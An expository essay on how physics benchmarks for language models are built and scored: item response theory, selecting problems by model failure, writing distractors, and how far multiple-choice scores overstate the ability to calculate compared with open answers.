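The item with low discrimination barely separates the two models, although it is just as difficult as the others. Guessing also narrows the gap between them, because it helps the weaker model more.

Researchers have started fitting such formulas to language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses three versions on mathematics and general-knowledge tests: one with difficulty alone, one that adds discrimination, and one that also adds the guessing floor. The simplest version assumes that all items discriminate equally. That assumption failed for all eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which treats a safe response to a prompt as a correct answer.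 Within each benchmark, discrimination varied by about a factor of ten.

Difficult items don't necessarily discriminate well between stronger and weaker models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) analyses MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. College mathematics, abstract algebra and high-school mathematics were relatively difficult but had the lowest average discrimination of all the subjects. Difficulty estimates become unstable when discrimination is close to zero, so the evidence that these subjects discriminate poorly is stronger than the evidence that they are difficult.

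The main obstacle is limited data. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, while model evaluations have many items and few models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested how much this matters by fitting the formula to different random splits of the data. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one fit kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other fit. On a second benchmark, they kept 38%. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates toward typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

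Expert-written physics sets have even less data. TPBench's first evaluation covered 57 problems and ten language models. An item-response model with a difficulty and a discrimination value for each problem would have to estimate 114 problem values and ten abilities from 570 success rates, many of which are 0% or 100%.

A single difficulty value per item may also not be enough, because a model's training can make some items easier for it than its overall ability would predict. This may have happened with PhysElite's Hard problems. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) accounts for this by giving every model and every item a position in a shared space. For a given overall ability and item difficulty, a model is more likely to succeed on an item the closer the two are in that space.

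Negative discrimination means that stronger models do worse on an item, which would be a useful warning that its answer key is wrong. Some fits can't show this because they require discrimination to be positive, as *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* does. In such a fit, a wrong key would tend to look like high difficulty or very weak discrimination.

### Do people and models find the same problems hard?

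Li and colleagues also used item response theory to measure how hard their exam questions were for the models themselves. They fitted the version with difficulty alone to the models' right and wrong answers. The resulting difficulty estimates agreed with the students' results even less than the models' explicit predictions had. Many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models.

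Some of this disagreement may come from the questions being too easy. If nearly every model answers a question correctly, the data can't show how much easier it is than another. Agreement might therefore be better on harder physics problems.

PhysReason gives some evidence that problems humans find harder are also harder for models. Its categories are based partly on the time students need, and all 15 models in its main comparison scored lower in each successively harder category. But these scores are averages over 300 problems, and averages can follow the human order even when agreement on individual problems is weak. PhysElite shows that even averages don't always follow the human order. Human labels are therefore reasonable guides to broad differences in difficulty, such as between undergraduate and research level, but poor predictors of which of two similar problems a model will fail.

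### Keeping the problems that models fail

Benchmark makers also use difficulty to decide which problems to keep. A common method is to test candidate problems on current models and discard the ones the models solve. This makes sense because a problem that every model solves adds the same amount to every score and can't help rank the models.

In item response theory, the information that a problem gives about a model's ability is $a^2P(1-P)$ if the problem can't be solved by guessing. Here $P$ is the model's chance of success, and $a$ measures how sharply the problem separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information is highest when $P$ is 50%, and at 95% it is less than a fifth of that. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) accordingly treats problems as most informative when their difficulty is close to the ability of the model being tested.

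A problem that every model fails has $P$ close to zero, so by the same formula it gives as little information about current models as a problem they all solve. This is a reason not to keep only the problems that models fail. Such a problem may become informative for a stronger model later, but only if it is sound.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 problems and 5% of them are flawed. Models miss 98% of the 50 flawed problems, because their answers don't match the wrong or arbitrary answer keys, and 5% of the 950 sound ones. Keeping only the missed problems leaves about 49 flawed and 48 sound, which raises the flawed share from 5% to 51%. A solver that made no physics errors would score about 50% on this set, and the other 50% would look like room for improvement.

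The effect gets worse as models improve, because they miss fewer sound problems while the flawed ones stay. With the same pool:

| Share of sound problems missed | Flawed problems kept | Sound problems kept | Flawed share of the new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 49 | 570 | 8% |
| 30% | 49 | 285 | 15% |
| 5% | 49 | 48 | 51% |
| 1% | 49 | 10 | 84% |

This method therefore did less damage when models were weak. Humanity's Last Exam accepted questions only after leading models had failed them. Reviewers later found wrong answers in its answer key, which is consistent with this effect but doesn't prove that the selection caused them.

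PhysUniBench uses a milder rule and removes only the problems that Qwen solved every time. But a problem with a wrong answer key would usually end up among those Qwen never solved. If Qwen's answers to it were correct but marked wrong, one of them could become a distractor unless a human check caught the error first.

Selecting problems by a model's failures also puts that model at a disadvantage. On PhysUniBench's level-5 multiple-choice problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 10.5%, well below chance, while GPT-5 scored 58.9%. Qwen's failures had determined which problems became multiple-choice, which distractors they had and which ones counted as level 5, so its score can't be compared fairly with those of other models.

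Model failure is more useful for deciding which problems experts should check. In the example above, reviewing the 97 missed problems would cover 49 of the 50 flawed ones with about a tenth of the work of reviewing the whole pool. PHYBench's reviewers similarly read models' answers to find ambiguous or misleading wording, and revised the problems before the final selection.

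## How are good wrong options written?

PhysUniBench takes its wrong options from a model's failed attempts. The older method, which comes from testing students, is to predict the mistakes a solver might make and offer the answer each one produces. A solver who makes one of those mistakes finds the result among the options and has no reason to doubt it. If the result isn't there, the solver learns that something went wrong and can try again, a chance that an open-answer item doesn't give.

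### One error for each option

Take a solid cylinder that starts from rest and rolls down a slope without slipping. How fast is it moving after it has descended 2.0 m, with $g = 9.8$ m/s²? The gravitational energy it loses goes partly into moving forward and partly into spinning:

$$mgh = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}I\omega^2.$$

Here $\omega$ is the rate of rotation and $I$ is the moment of inertia, the rotational counterpart of mass. A round body of radius $R$ has $I = kmR^2$, where $k$ depends on how its mass is distributed. Rolling without slipping means $\omega = v/R$, so the mass and radius cancel:

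$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2gh}{1+k}}.$$

| Option | $k$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 4.43 m/s | 1 | Uses a hoop's moment of inertia |
| 5.11 m/s (key) | 1/2 | None |
| 5.29 m/s | 2/5 | Uses a solid sphere's moment of inertia |
| 6.26 m/s | 0 | Ignores rotation |

A solver who picks 6.26 has treated the cylinder like a block sliding on ice, which is a mistake about the physics. The other two distractors are for solvers who know that spinning takes energy but use the wrong value of $k$, so these options mostly test memory.

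The same wrong answer can also come from two different errors. A solver who uses the right moment of inertia but forgets the ½ in front of $I\omega^2$ gets 4.43 m/s too. A teacher who sees that choice can't tell which mistake the student made.

### How close two options can be

The answer for a sphere is only 3.5% above the key. In an open-answer version with a 5% tolerance, the grader would accept 4.86 to 5.37 m/s, so a solver who used the wrong shape would get full credit. A 2% tolerance (5.01 to 5.21 m/s) would exclude the sphere answer.

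In the multiple-choice version, rounding can lead a solver to the wrong option after sound reasoning. The midpoint between 5.11 and 5.29 is about 1.8% above the key, so a solver whose rounding errors raise the answer by more than that will pick 5.29. Using $g = 10$ gives 5.16 m/s, which is still closer to the key but uses more than half of that margin. If the writer rounded the options to one significant figure, both would be 5 m/s.

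The writer could instead ask what fraction of the kinetic energy is rotational. That fraction is $k/(1+k)$, or 1/3 for the cylinder and 2/7 for the sphere, a gap of 14%. But this version would lose the most useful distractor, the answer obtained by ignoring rotation. That answer would now be zero, which hardly anyone would choose when the question mentions rotational energy.

### Taking wrong options from students

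Physics education researchers collect errors from students, because a physicist inventing them may miss the ones students really make. Their best-known products are concept inventories, standardized multiple-choice tests of whether students understand the ideas in a subject. The Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes and colleagues published in 1992, covers Newtonian mechanics and uses common-sense beliefs as wrong options. For example, many students think a ball thrown upward still carries a force from the hand, so a question about the forces on the ball includes that force in some of its wrong options.

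*Constructing a Multiple-Choice Assessment For Upper-Division Quantum Physics* (2013) describes how Sadaghiani, Miller and colleagues turned an open-answer test into a multiple-choice one. They sorted written answers from 72 students at two universities into groups of similar ideas, made the groups into options, and checked the options against published research on student difficulties.

One of their questions is about a particle trapped between two walls. The particle has energy states $\psi_1, \psi_2, \psi_3$ and so on, with energies proportional to $1, 4, 9$ and so on. In a single energy state, the probability of finding the particle at a given place never changes. In a mixture of two states it oscillates, and it does so faster when their energies are further apart. The question asks which of these varies fastest:

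- $\psi_1$
- $\psi_4$
- an equal mixture of $\psi_2$ and $\psi_3$ (energy gap $9-4=5$)
- an equal mixture of $\psi_1$ and $\psi_3$ (energy gap $9-1=8$, the key)
- none of them, because they are all constant

Only 12% of students at one university and 25% at the other chose the correct answer. The most popular option at both was the mixture of $\psi_2$ and $\psi_3$. In interviews, every student rejected $\psi_1$ because of its shape or because it has the lowest energy. None gave the correct reason, which is that a single energy state never varies. One student who picked $\psi_4$ explained that the highest energy level should vary fastest. In the revised question, the only single state is $\psi_5$, which has the highest energy on the list and should attract students who reason the same way.

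### Item difficulty and discrimination

Teachers usually summarize an item's performance with two numbers, difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the share of students who answer correctly, so a higher value means an easier item. Discrimination measures whether strong students do better on the item than weak ones. A common method is to rank students by total score, then subtract the share of correct answers in the bottom 27% from the share in the top 27%.

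Suppose 100 students answer the cylinder item as follows:

| Option | All 100 | Top 27 | Bottom 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.43 m/s | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| 5.11 m/s (key) | 50 | 21 | 7 |
| 5.29 m/s | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 6.26 m/s | 28 | 1 | 13 |

The difficulty is 0.50 and the discrimination is $(21-7)/27 = 0.52$. Sadaghiani and colleagues regard about 50% correct as ideal, and they revised the question about the trapped particle because it was too hard and discriminated poorly. Unlike the parameters in item response theory, these measures of difficulty and discrimination depend on the particular class that took the test.

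Counting how many students choose each distractor is also useful. A distractor that nobody chooses serves no purpose, and one chosen by many more strong students than weak ones may be a correct answer that the writer overlooked.

Diener, Frick and Kriek (2026), in *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors*, go further and measure how evenly the wrong answers spread over the distractors. If $p_i$ is the share of wrong answers that went to distractor $i$, the effective number of distractors in use is

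$$D' = 2^{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i}.$$

In the table above, the 50 students who answered wrongly split 12, 10 and 28 across the three distractors, which gives $D' = 2.7$ out of a possible 3. If all 50 had chosen 6.26 m/s, $D'$ would be 1. $D'$ is then divided by the number of distractors so that items with different numbers of options can be compared.

They applied this measure to the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, a 47-item concept inventory, using answers from two groups, of 48 and 206 students, at a university in Botswana. Seven items had both very low scores and highly concentrated wrong answers. On those items, about 80% of the wrong answers in each group were ones that earlier research had linked to a specific misconception. Across all 36 items with a documented misconception, the share was about two-thirds.

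In 13 of 14 comparisons, among students who got one of the seven items wrong, those with higher total scores were more likely to choose the misconception. This makes sense if a good distractor requires partial knowledge, because students who know nothing have to guess. For example, a student has to know something about rolling to get 5.29 m/s.

When wrong answers concentrate on one option, students may share a misconception, but Diener and colleagues point out that a wrong answer key or a second correct option produces the same pattern. Students may also share a misconception when their answers are evenly spread, because several options can express it.

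### Do students' distractors catch models?

Most concept inventories have been public for years, so a model's high score may partly reflect memory. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided this problem with a new 21-item test on relative motion that wasn't online. They gave each item 30 times to each of three models and compared their scores with those of 267 first-year physics students. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and the students 62%. GPT-5.2 scored 73% with its reasoning mode off and 85–86% with it on.

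Some distractors that drew many students had no effect on the models. On two items, 40% and 38% of students chose a single wrong option, but all 90 model responses to each item were correct. When models did fail, they usually failed differently from students. In all nine cases where a model chose the same distractor at least 40% of the time, that distractor was not the students' most popular wrong answer.

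In one item, a man on a bridge watches a boat pass along the river while a drone flies straight across. The question is whether the drone's speed is greater relative to the boat or to the bridge. It is greater relative to the boat, because the boat's motion adds a sideways component, and about 84% of students got this right. In all 30 runs, GPT-5.2 answered that the speeds were needed to decide. Its written descriptions show that it misread the drone's path in the drawing as running partly along the river. A teacher would read this choice as confusion about relative velocity, but the answer would have been correct for the path the model described.

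Another failure came from the translation of a single word. The Italian original of one item described a reference frame as fixed to a body, but the English translation used "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer in 97% of runs, while 87% of students got the item right. When Tufino and colleagues changed the word to "attached", the model answered correctly 80% of the time. Both Gemini models scored 100% with either word.

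So distractors written for students don't seem to mislead recent models much. Older models may have erred more like students, since Tufino and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a chatbot's errors on the Force Concept Inventory often mirrored student misconceptions. Most of the failures on the new test came from drawings, so it gives only indirect evidence about text problems like the rolling cylinder.

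### Distractors from language models

Language models can write wrong options much faster than experts can, and they write better ones when told which mistakes to expect. Scaria, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Structured Knowledge*, had Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, write 250 high-school physics questions with no extra material and another 250 with structured notes that included common misconceptions. Two experts agreed that every wrong option was plausible in 61% of the questions written without the notes and 80% of those written with them.

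These figures overstate the difference in distractors, because the experts stopped rating a question once they found that it or its key was wrong. Among the questions that passed the experts' check, the shares were about 80% and 91%. The second method also included an automatic check of each question, so the notes may not account for the whole difference.

Scaria and colleagues then tested some of the correct questions on 145 ninth-grade students, who reported when they were guessing. Their guesses were right 37% of the time on questions written without notes and 28% of the time on questions written with them. Chance level was 25%, so the distractors in the questions written with notes did very little to help students guess the answer.

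Expert-written distractors have weaknesses too. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) found that the correct answers to factual exam questions tend to be more common in large text collections than the distractors. With Wikipedia as the collection, always picking the most common option scored up to 9% above chance. Distractors written by language models often showed a similar pattern. Zotos and colleagues left out questions with numerical options, so the pattern probably matters less for calculated answers.

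Language models can introduce flawed distractors when they add options to an existing test, as happened with MMLU-Pro, a revision of the general-knowledge test MMLU. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge both versions. The share of questions with an implausible distractor rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the added distractors is "does not change", which means the same thing. Ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, but some of that drop must come from questions like this one, where a model can get the physics right and still be marked wrong.

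For PhysUniBench, Wang and colleagues randomly picked three of Qwen's 16 wrong answers to each problem as distractors, so each distractor is a mistake that a model made. But a random draw doesn't favour common mistakes over rare ones or separate physics errors from algebra slips. Sadaghiani and colleagues, by contrast, grouped their students' answers by idea first.

A large share of the wrong answers in such a draw may come from algebra slips. Wang and colleagues examined 212 wrong answers that GPT-4o gave to open mechanics problems, and found calculation errors in 62% of them and missing physics knowledge in only 13%. In the cylinder problem, an arithmetic slip might give 4.96 m/s. Only a solver who made the same slip would choose that distractor, and anyone who made a different one would see that their answer wasn't listed. Choosing the wrong answers that a model gives most often, or that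 several models share, would probably work better.

### BenchMarker's 19 writing rules

BenchMarker is a toolkit that looks for flaws in multiple-choice tests, including questions that are already online and options that let a model answer without reading the stem. It also checks each question against 19 writing rules that come from nursing education. For each rule, a language model receives a definition, three examples that break it and three that don't. Balepur and colleagues name four aims that the rules serve, and all 19 fit under them roughly like this:

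| Aim | Rules | How the cylinder item could break one |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Ask one focused question; state the full problem in the stem; use clear language; avoid vague terms such as "often"; leave out unneeded information | The stem asks only "What about the cylinder?" |
| Correct format | Have a single best answer; make all distractors plausible; don't use fill-in-the-blank stems | The options include both 5.11 m/s and 511 cm/s |
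| No giveaways | Keep the grammar of stem and options consistent; don't repeat words from the stem in the key; avoid logical cues; don't build the key from elements that recur in the distractors; keep options similar in length; avoid absolute terms such as "always" | Only the key has three significant figures |
| Nothing misleading | List numbers in ascending order; avoid negative stems, "all of the above", "none of the above" and combinations such as "A and B only" | The options run 6.26, 4.43, 5.29, 5.11 |

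The judge is only moderately reliable. On questions from AI benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 23 models at this task, agreed with human labels 81.5% of the time. Most labels were "no flaw", so a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed 74.4% of the time. Gemini's Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53 on these questions and only about 0.3 on exams written for students, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A single flag therefore justifies reviewing a question but not deleting it. The comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro is more trustworthy than either set of percentages, because the same judge checked both.

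Balepur and colleagues used the toolkit to audit 12 benchmarks. Education researchers consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more of the rules. By that standard, 64% of the sampled MMLU questions failed, and so did 77% of those from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level set that experts wrote with help from language models. The ten models averaged 45% on the failing SuperGPQA questions and 57% on the rest. Across all 12 benchmarks, removing the failing questions changed some models' rankings by up to two places.

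Bad writing may not have caused the 12-point gap on SuperGPQA, since harder topics may also be harder to write about clearly. Some rules also matter much more than others. About half of the SuperGPQA questions broke the rule about ascending order, which is unlikely to confuse a model that has calculated the answer. Physicists may break the rule about unneeded information on purpose, to test whether a solver can pick out the relevant data. For calculation problems, the rules about a single best answer and plausible distractors matter most, and only someone who can do the physics can judge whether a question follows them.

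### How many options?

More options lower the chance of guessing correctly, from 33% with three to 25% with four and 10% with ten, but only if solvers can't easily rule out the extra ones. Another question from the quantum test had five options, two of which attracted between 0% and 2% of the students. By Diener and colleagues' measure, the question effectively had about two distractors instead of four. A student who could rule out the two unpopular options had a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, instead of one in five.

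Michael Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of research on human tests concluded that three options are optimal for multiple-choice items, partly because extra options take people longer to read and teachers longer to write. Reading time hardly matters for a language model, so the case for giving it more options is stronger, as long as the extra distractors are sound.

That condition is hard to meet. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. If each new distractor had a 2% chance of also being correct, adding six would give about 11% of the questions more than one correct answer ($1 - 0.98^6$), which is close to the increase that BenchMarker found.

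The cylinder item has room for one more good distractor, 3.96 m/s, which a solver gets by forgetting the ½ in front of $mv^2$. This value is well away from the other options. Forgetting to take the square root gives 26.1, which would be a much worse distractor. A rolling cylinder can't be faster than a block sliding without friction, which reaches 6.26 m/s, so a solver who knows this can reject 26.1 m/s without working out the cylinder's speed.

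## How far do multiple-choice scores overstate the ability to calculate?

A solver can also reject two of the cylinder item's existing options without calculating the speed. A solid cylinder's mass is neither all on its axis nor all at its rim, so $k$ must be between 0 and 1, which rules out 6.26 m/s ($k=0$) and 4.43 m/s ($k=1$). A solver who has forgotten the cylinder's moment of inertia can then guess between the remaining options, 5.11 and 5.29 m/s, and be right half the time.

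### Reaching the key without the full calculation

The same solver can do better by working backwards. Rearranging the speed formula gives $k = 2gh/v^2 - 1$, and substituting the two remaining options for $v$ gives 0.50 and 0.40. The solver then only has to recognize 0.50 as the value for a cylinder, which is easier than recalling it.

Checking units and limiting cases can be even more powerful when the options are formulas. Suppose the capacitor item, with its two insulating materials, offered these four:

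- $2\pi(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)\,\dfrac{ab}{b-a}$ (key)
- $4\pi(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)\,\dfrac{ab}{b-a}$
- $2\pi\,\dfrac{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}\,\dfrac{ab}{b-a}$
- $2\pi(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)\,\dfrac{b-a}{ab}$

Capacitance has the units of permittivity times length, which rules out the last formula. If the two materials are identical, the answer must reduce to the textbook result for a single material, $4\pi\varepsilon\,ab/(b-a)$. The second formula gives twice that and the third gives a quarter of it. This leaves only the correct answer, which the solver has found without using Gauss's law or considering the boundary between the materials. In an open-answer version, the solver could use these checks to catch a wrong answer but would still have to derive the right one.

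A solver who miscalculates can also get the right answer by picking the nearest option. In the cylinder item, any result between 4.77 and 5.20 m/s is closer to the correct answer than to any other option, so a result almost 7% too low still earns full credit.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give an example of a model choosing the option closest to its own result. A question in MMLU-Pro asks for the total entropy change when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The gas gains 2.88 J/K and its surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is zero. Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's gain, didn't find 2.88 among the ten options, and chose 3.2 J/K. The correct option, "0", was the only one without a unit, so a solver could have singled it out without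 knowing any thermodynamics.

Models also try again when their result isn't among the options. Chandak and colleagues found that every model they evaluated wrote longer responses when given options, typically because it solved the problem first and then started over or went through the options one by one.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models with and without answer options on questions from 15 benchmarks, mostly on general knowledge, mathematics and economics. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options. This gap may be too high because the free answers were graded by fixed rules, which counted a numerical answer as wrong even if only its last digit was off. When a reasoning model answered a question correctly only with options, it had picked the option nearest to its own result in about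 23% of cases, so picking the nearest option seems to explain only a minority of these correct answers.

### Correcting for guesses

The simplest correction assumes that a solver either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share $s$ of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is $p = s + (1-s)/4$. Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{p-\frac14}{1-\frac14}.$$

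A score of 80.1%, for example, becomes 73.5%, and a score of 25% becomes zero.

This removes too little if the solver can reject some options before guessing. The next table shows the expected scores of solvers that can calculate a given share of the answers. On the rest, they either guess blindly or first eliminate two of the four options, as in the cylinder item.

| Answers calculated | Score with blind guesses | Score after eliminating two options | The latter score, corrected |
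|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| 80% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| 95% | 96.3% | 97.5% | 96.7% |

Ruling out wrong options narrows the gap between weak and strong solvers even more than blind guessing does, but neither can explain much of a score near 100%.

### 670 problems with and without options

Ran, Ma and colleagues measured the effect on calculation problems from AtmosSci-Bench, another group's multiple-choice test in atmospheric science, rather than their own AtmosCoder-Bench. AtmosSci-Bench has 67 problem templates with ten sets of numbers each, or 670 problems.

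In option mode, the model saw four options and returned a letter. In code mode, it saw no options and wrote a Python function that had to produce a result within 5% of the answer key. Ran, Ma and colleagues ran both modes for three of the models. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-72B, they used the option-mode scores published with AtmosSci-Bench. They also regraded the code answers with tolerances of 10% and 20% to check whether near misses were causing the gap between the two modes.

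| Model | Code, 5% | Code, 10% | Code, 20% | Options | Options, corrected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 60.0% | 61.0% | 61.9% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 53.0% | 54.6% | 55.7% | 88.5% | 84.7% | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.3% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 88.1% | 84.1% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6% | 50.6% | 53.0% | 80.1% | 73.5% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.2% | 28.1% | 29.6% | 63.3% | 51.1% | 21.5 |
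| Qwen-2.5-72B | 19.3% | 20.0% | 21.9% | 57.0% | 42.7% | 20.8 |

Even with the correction to the option scores and the 20% tolerance for the code scores, the option scores are 20 to 39 points higher, as rounded by Ran, Ma and colleagues. Quadrupling the tolerance raised the code scores by at most 3.4 points, so few of the wrong answers were near misses.

The two formats also rank the models differently. GPT-5.5 scores 6 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash when the models have to compute the answer, but 8 points lower when they can choose from a list.

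Part of the gap comes from faulty problems. Ran, Ma and colleagues had two models audit the templates and two solve them without seeing the key, with GPT-5.4 in both roles. They condemned a template only if both auditors flagged it and the two solvers either agreed on an answer that contradicted the key or disagreed with each other. After clearing two templates whose keys were correct but in a different unit, they had condemned 19 of the 67. That left 480 problems, and option-mode scores on these exist only for the three models they ran themselves:

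| Model | Options, corrected | Code, 20% | Gap on 480 problems | Gap on all 670 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 95.3% | 79.8% | 15.5 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 69.0% | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.7% | 60.0% | 26.7 | 38.3 |

The gap is now 12 to 27 points, so the faulty templates accounted for between 30% and 50% of it in these models.

The scores on all 670 problems and on the 480 that remained imply the scores on the 190 that were rejected. On those 190, Gemini chose the option marked correct about 89% of the time, but its program produced the answer in the key only about 14% of the time. The figures are 66% and 8% for GPT-5.5, and 83% and 7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. When the key is wrong, a model that computes the right answer fails in code mode. In multiple-choice mode, its answer isn't among the options, but it can still work out which one the writer intended.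 A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a test's keys are right.

### Is the remaining gap about calculation?

Code mode requires a working program as well as correct physics, but the programming doesn't seem to affect capable models' scores much. On AtmosCoder-Bench's 436 problems, GPT-5.5 scored 90.8% with a program and 88.1% in prose, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 81.7% with a program and 83.1% in prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen-2.5-72B were not tested in prose. Having to write a program could lower the score of Qwen, the weakest of the six models, so the gap between its multiple-choice and code scores may overstate how much the answer options help it.

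Code mode is also stricter about problems with several parts, because the program has to get every quantity right. In multiple choice, a model can pick the correct letter even if it would have computed one of the quantities wrongly.

The larger worry is that some of the 480 remaining problems may still be underspecified. The same models do much better on AtmosCoder-Bench, with the same code mode and 5% tolerance:

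| Model | AtmosCoder-Bench | AtmosSci-Bench, 480 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 96.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The AtmosSci-Bench problems may be harder. AtmosCoder-Bench also favours strong models, because some of its problems were included only if models from three developers agreed on the answer. But an expert read every AtmosCoder-Bench problem before release. An AtmosSci-Bench template stayed in unless both auditing models flagged it and the blind solutions confirmed a fault, so some AtmosSci-Bench problems with missing information probably remain. When an answer depends on an unstated convention, a solver can't compute it but can often recognize it in a list.

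Gemini's corrected option score on the 480 problems, 95.3%, is almost the same as its code score on AtmosCoder-Bench. If the two sets were equally difficult, underspecified problems could account for its whole 15.5-point gap, but nobody has shown that they are. Remaining faults in the problems, the need to write code and stricter marking would all widen the gap, so 12 to 27 points is best read as an upper estimate of how much answer options raise scores on well-posed calculation problems.

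A cleaner experiment would start from vetted open-answer problems and add options to them. Ran, Ma and colleagues reasonably chose an existing test so that neither format would have an advantage by design, but this meant their experiment also had that test's faults.

### GPQA without its options

Chandak and colleagues removed the options from GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA with more reliable answer keys. Two of the researchers kept the 126 questions they judged to have a single, specific answer without the options. The other 72 depended on the options for part of their meaning or had more than one defensible answer.

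On the 126 questions, models scored over 20 points lower without answer options, and the best reached 60%. Those scores are from mid-2025 and don't describe current models. Part of the drop occurs because models can no longer guess from the options. A model that can solve 60% of the questions and guesses correctly on a quarter of the rest would score 70% with options, so guessing could account for about half of a 20-point drop.

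In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), eleven models answered GPQA Diamond questions both with and without answer options, and five language models graded the free-form answers by majority vote.

| | With options | With options, corrected | Without options | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | 66% | 55% | 51% | 4 |
| Best model | 91% | 88% | 77% | 11 |

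The uncorrected falls are 15 and 14 points. Chen doesn't apply the chance correction, which removes most of the average model's fall and much less of the best model's. Missing precision could account for some of the remaining fall, since over a third of the questions in GPQA Diamond failed Chandak and colleagues' check.

Chen also counted the questions that every model got wrong. Without options, all 18 models in a larger group failed 10 of 79 questions. With options, there was almost no question that every model got wrong. Chen calls this decisive evidence that the open format makes models fail the same questions. But if 18 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is only 0.6% ($0.75^{18}$). So even if options only gave models a chance to guess, at least one model would be right on nearly every question that none of them can solve.

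Real models don't guess independently, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. The count without answer options also depends on how strict the panel is, falling to 3 questions if one grader's approval is enough and rising to 19 if all the graders must approve.

### Do the formats agree question by question?

Two formats can give similar averages while crediting a model for different questions. To measure this, Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π, which compares how often two sets of marks agree with how often they would agree by chance:

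$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2.$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of questions on which the two sets of marks agree, and $m$ is the share of answers marked correct, averaged over the two sets. As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with answer options and 50 right without them, and the two results match on 64 questions. Then $m = 0.65$, $P_e = 0.545$ and $\pi = 0.21$. Most of the 64% agreement would occur by chance.

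Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based check of its free answers on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Multiple-choice scoring had an agreement (π) of only 0.26 with the check. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got credit on multiple choice for a question it had got wrong without options. A small language model that compared the same free answers with the key reached 0.97. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, where people graded the free answers, multiple choice again agreed with the human grades far less than model graders did.

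This comparison makes multiple choice look weaker than it is. The small model graded the same responses that received the reference marks, while the multiple-choice marks came from a separate attempt at each question. A model that solves a problem only some of the time will often get different results on two attempts, even in the same format.

Another of their tests suggests how much this could matter. They showed the model one option at a time and gave credit only if it accepted the correct answer and rejected every wrong one. The average score was about 50%, almost the same as the 52% for free answers, but agreement with the free answers was still only π = 0.43. A fairer test would also compare two separate sets of free answers, to show how much agreement is possible.

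### Answering from the options alone

A model that does well without seeing the question isn't calculating the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, and tested it on questions it hadn't trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. After correcting for guessing, the scores are about 19% and 34%. The extra wrong options that a language model wrote for MMLU-Pro therefore made the correct answer easier to pick out, at least for a model trained to do so. In one biology question, the correct answer lists six cell components, while most of the other options list three.

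When Raman and colleagues gave models the options without any such training, most did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, relative to chance. This is compatible with the earlier result because training lets a model learn how a particular test's wrong options differ from its correct ones, and a model that sees one question at a time has little opportunity to learn this. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

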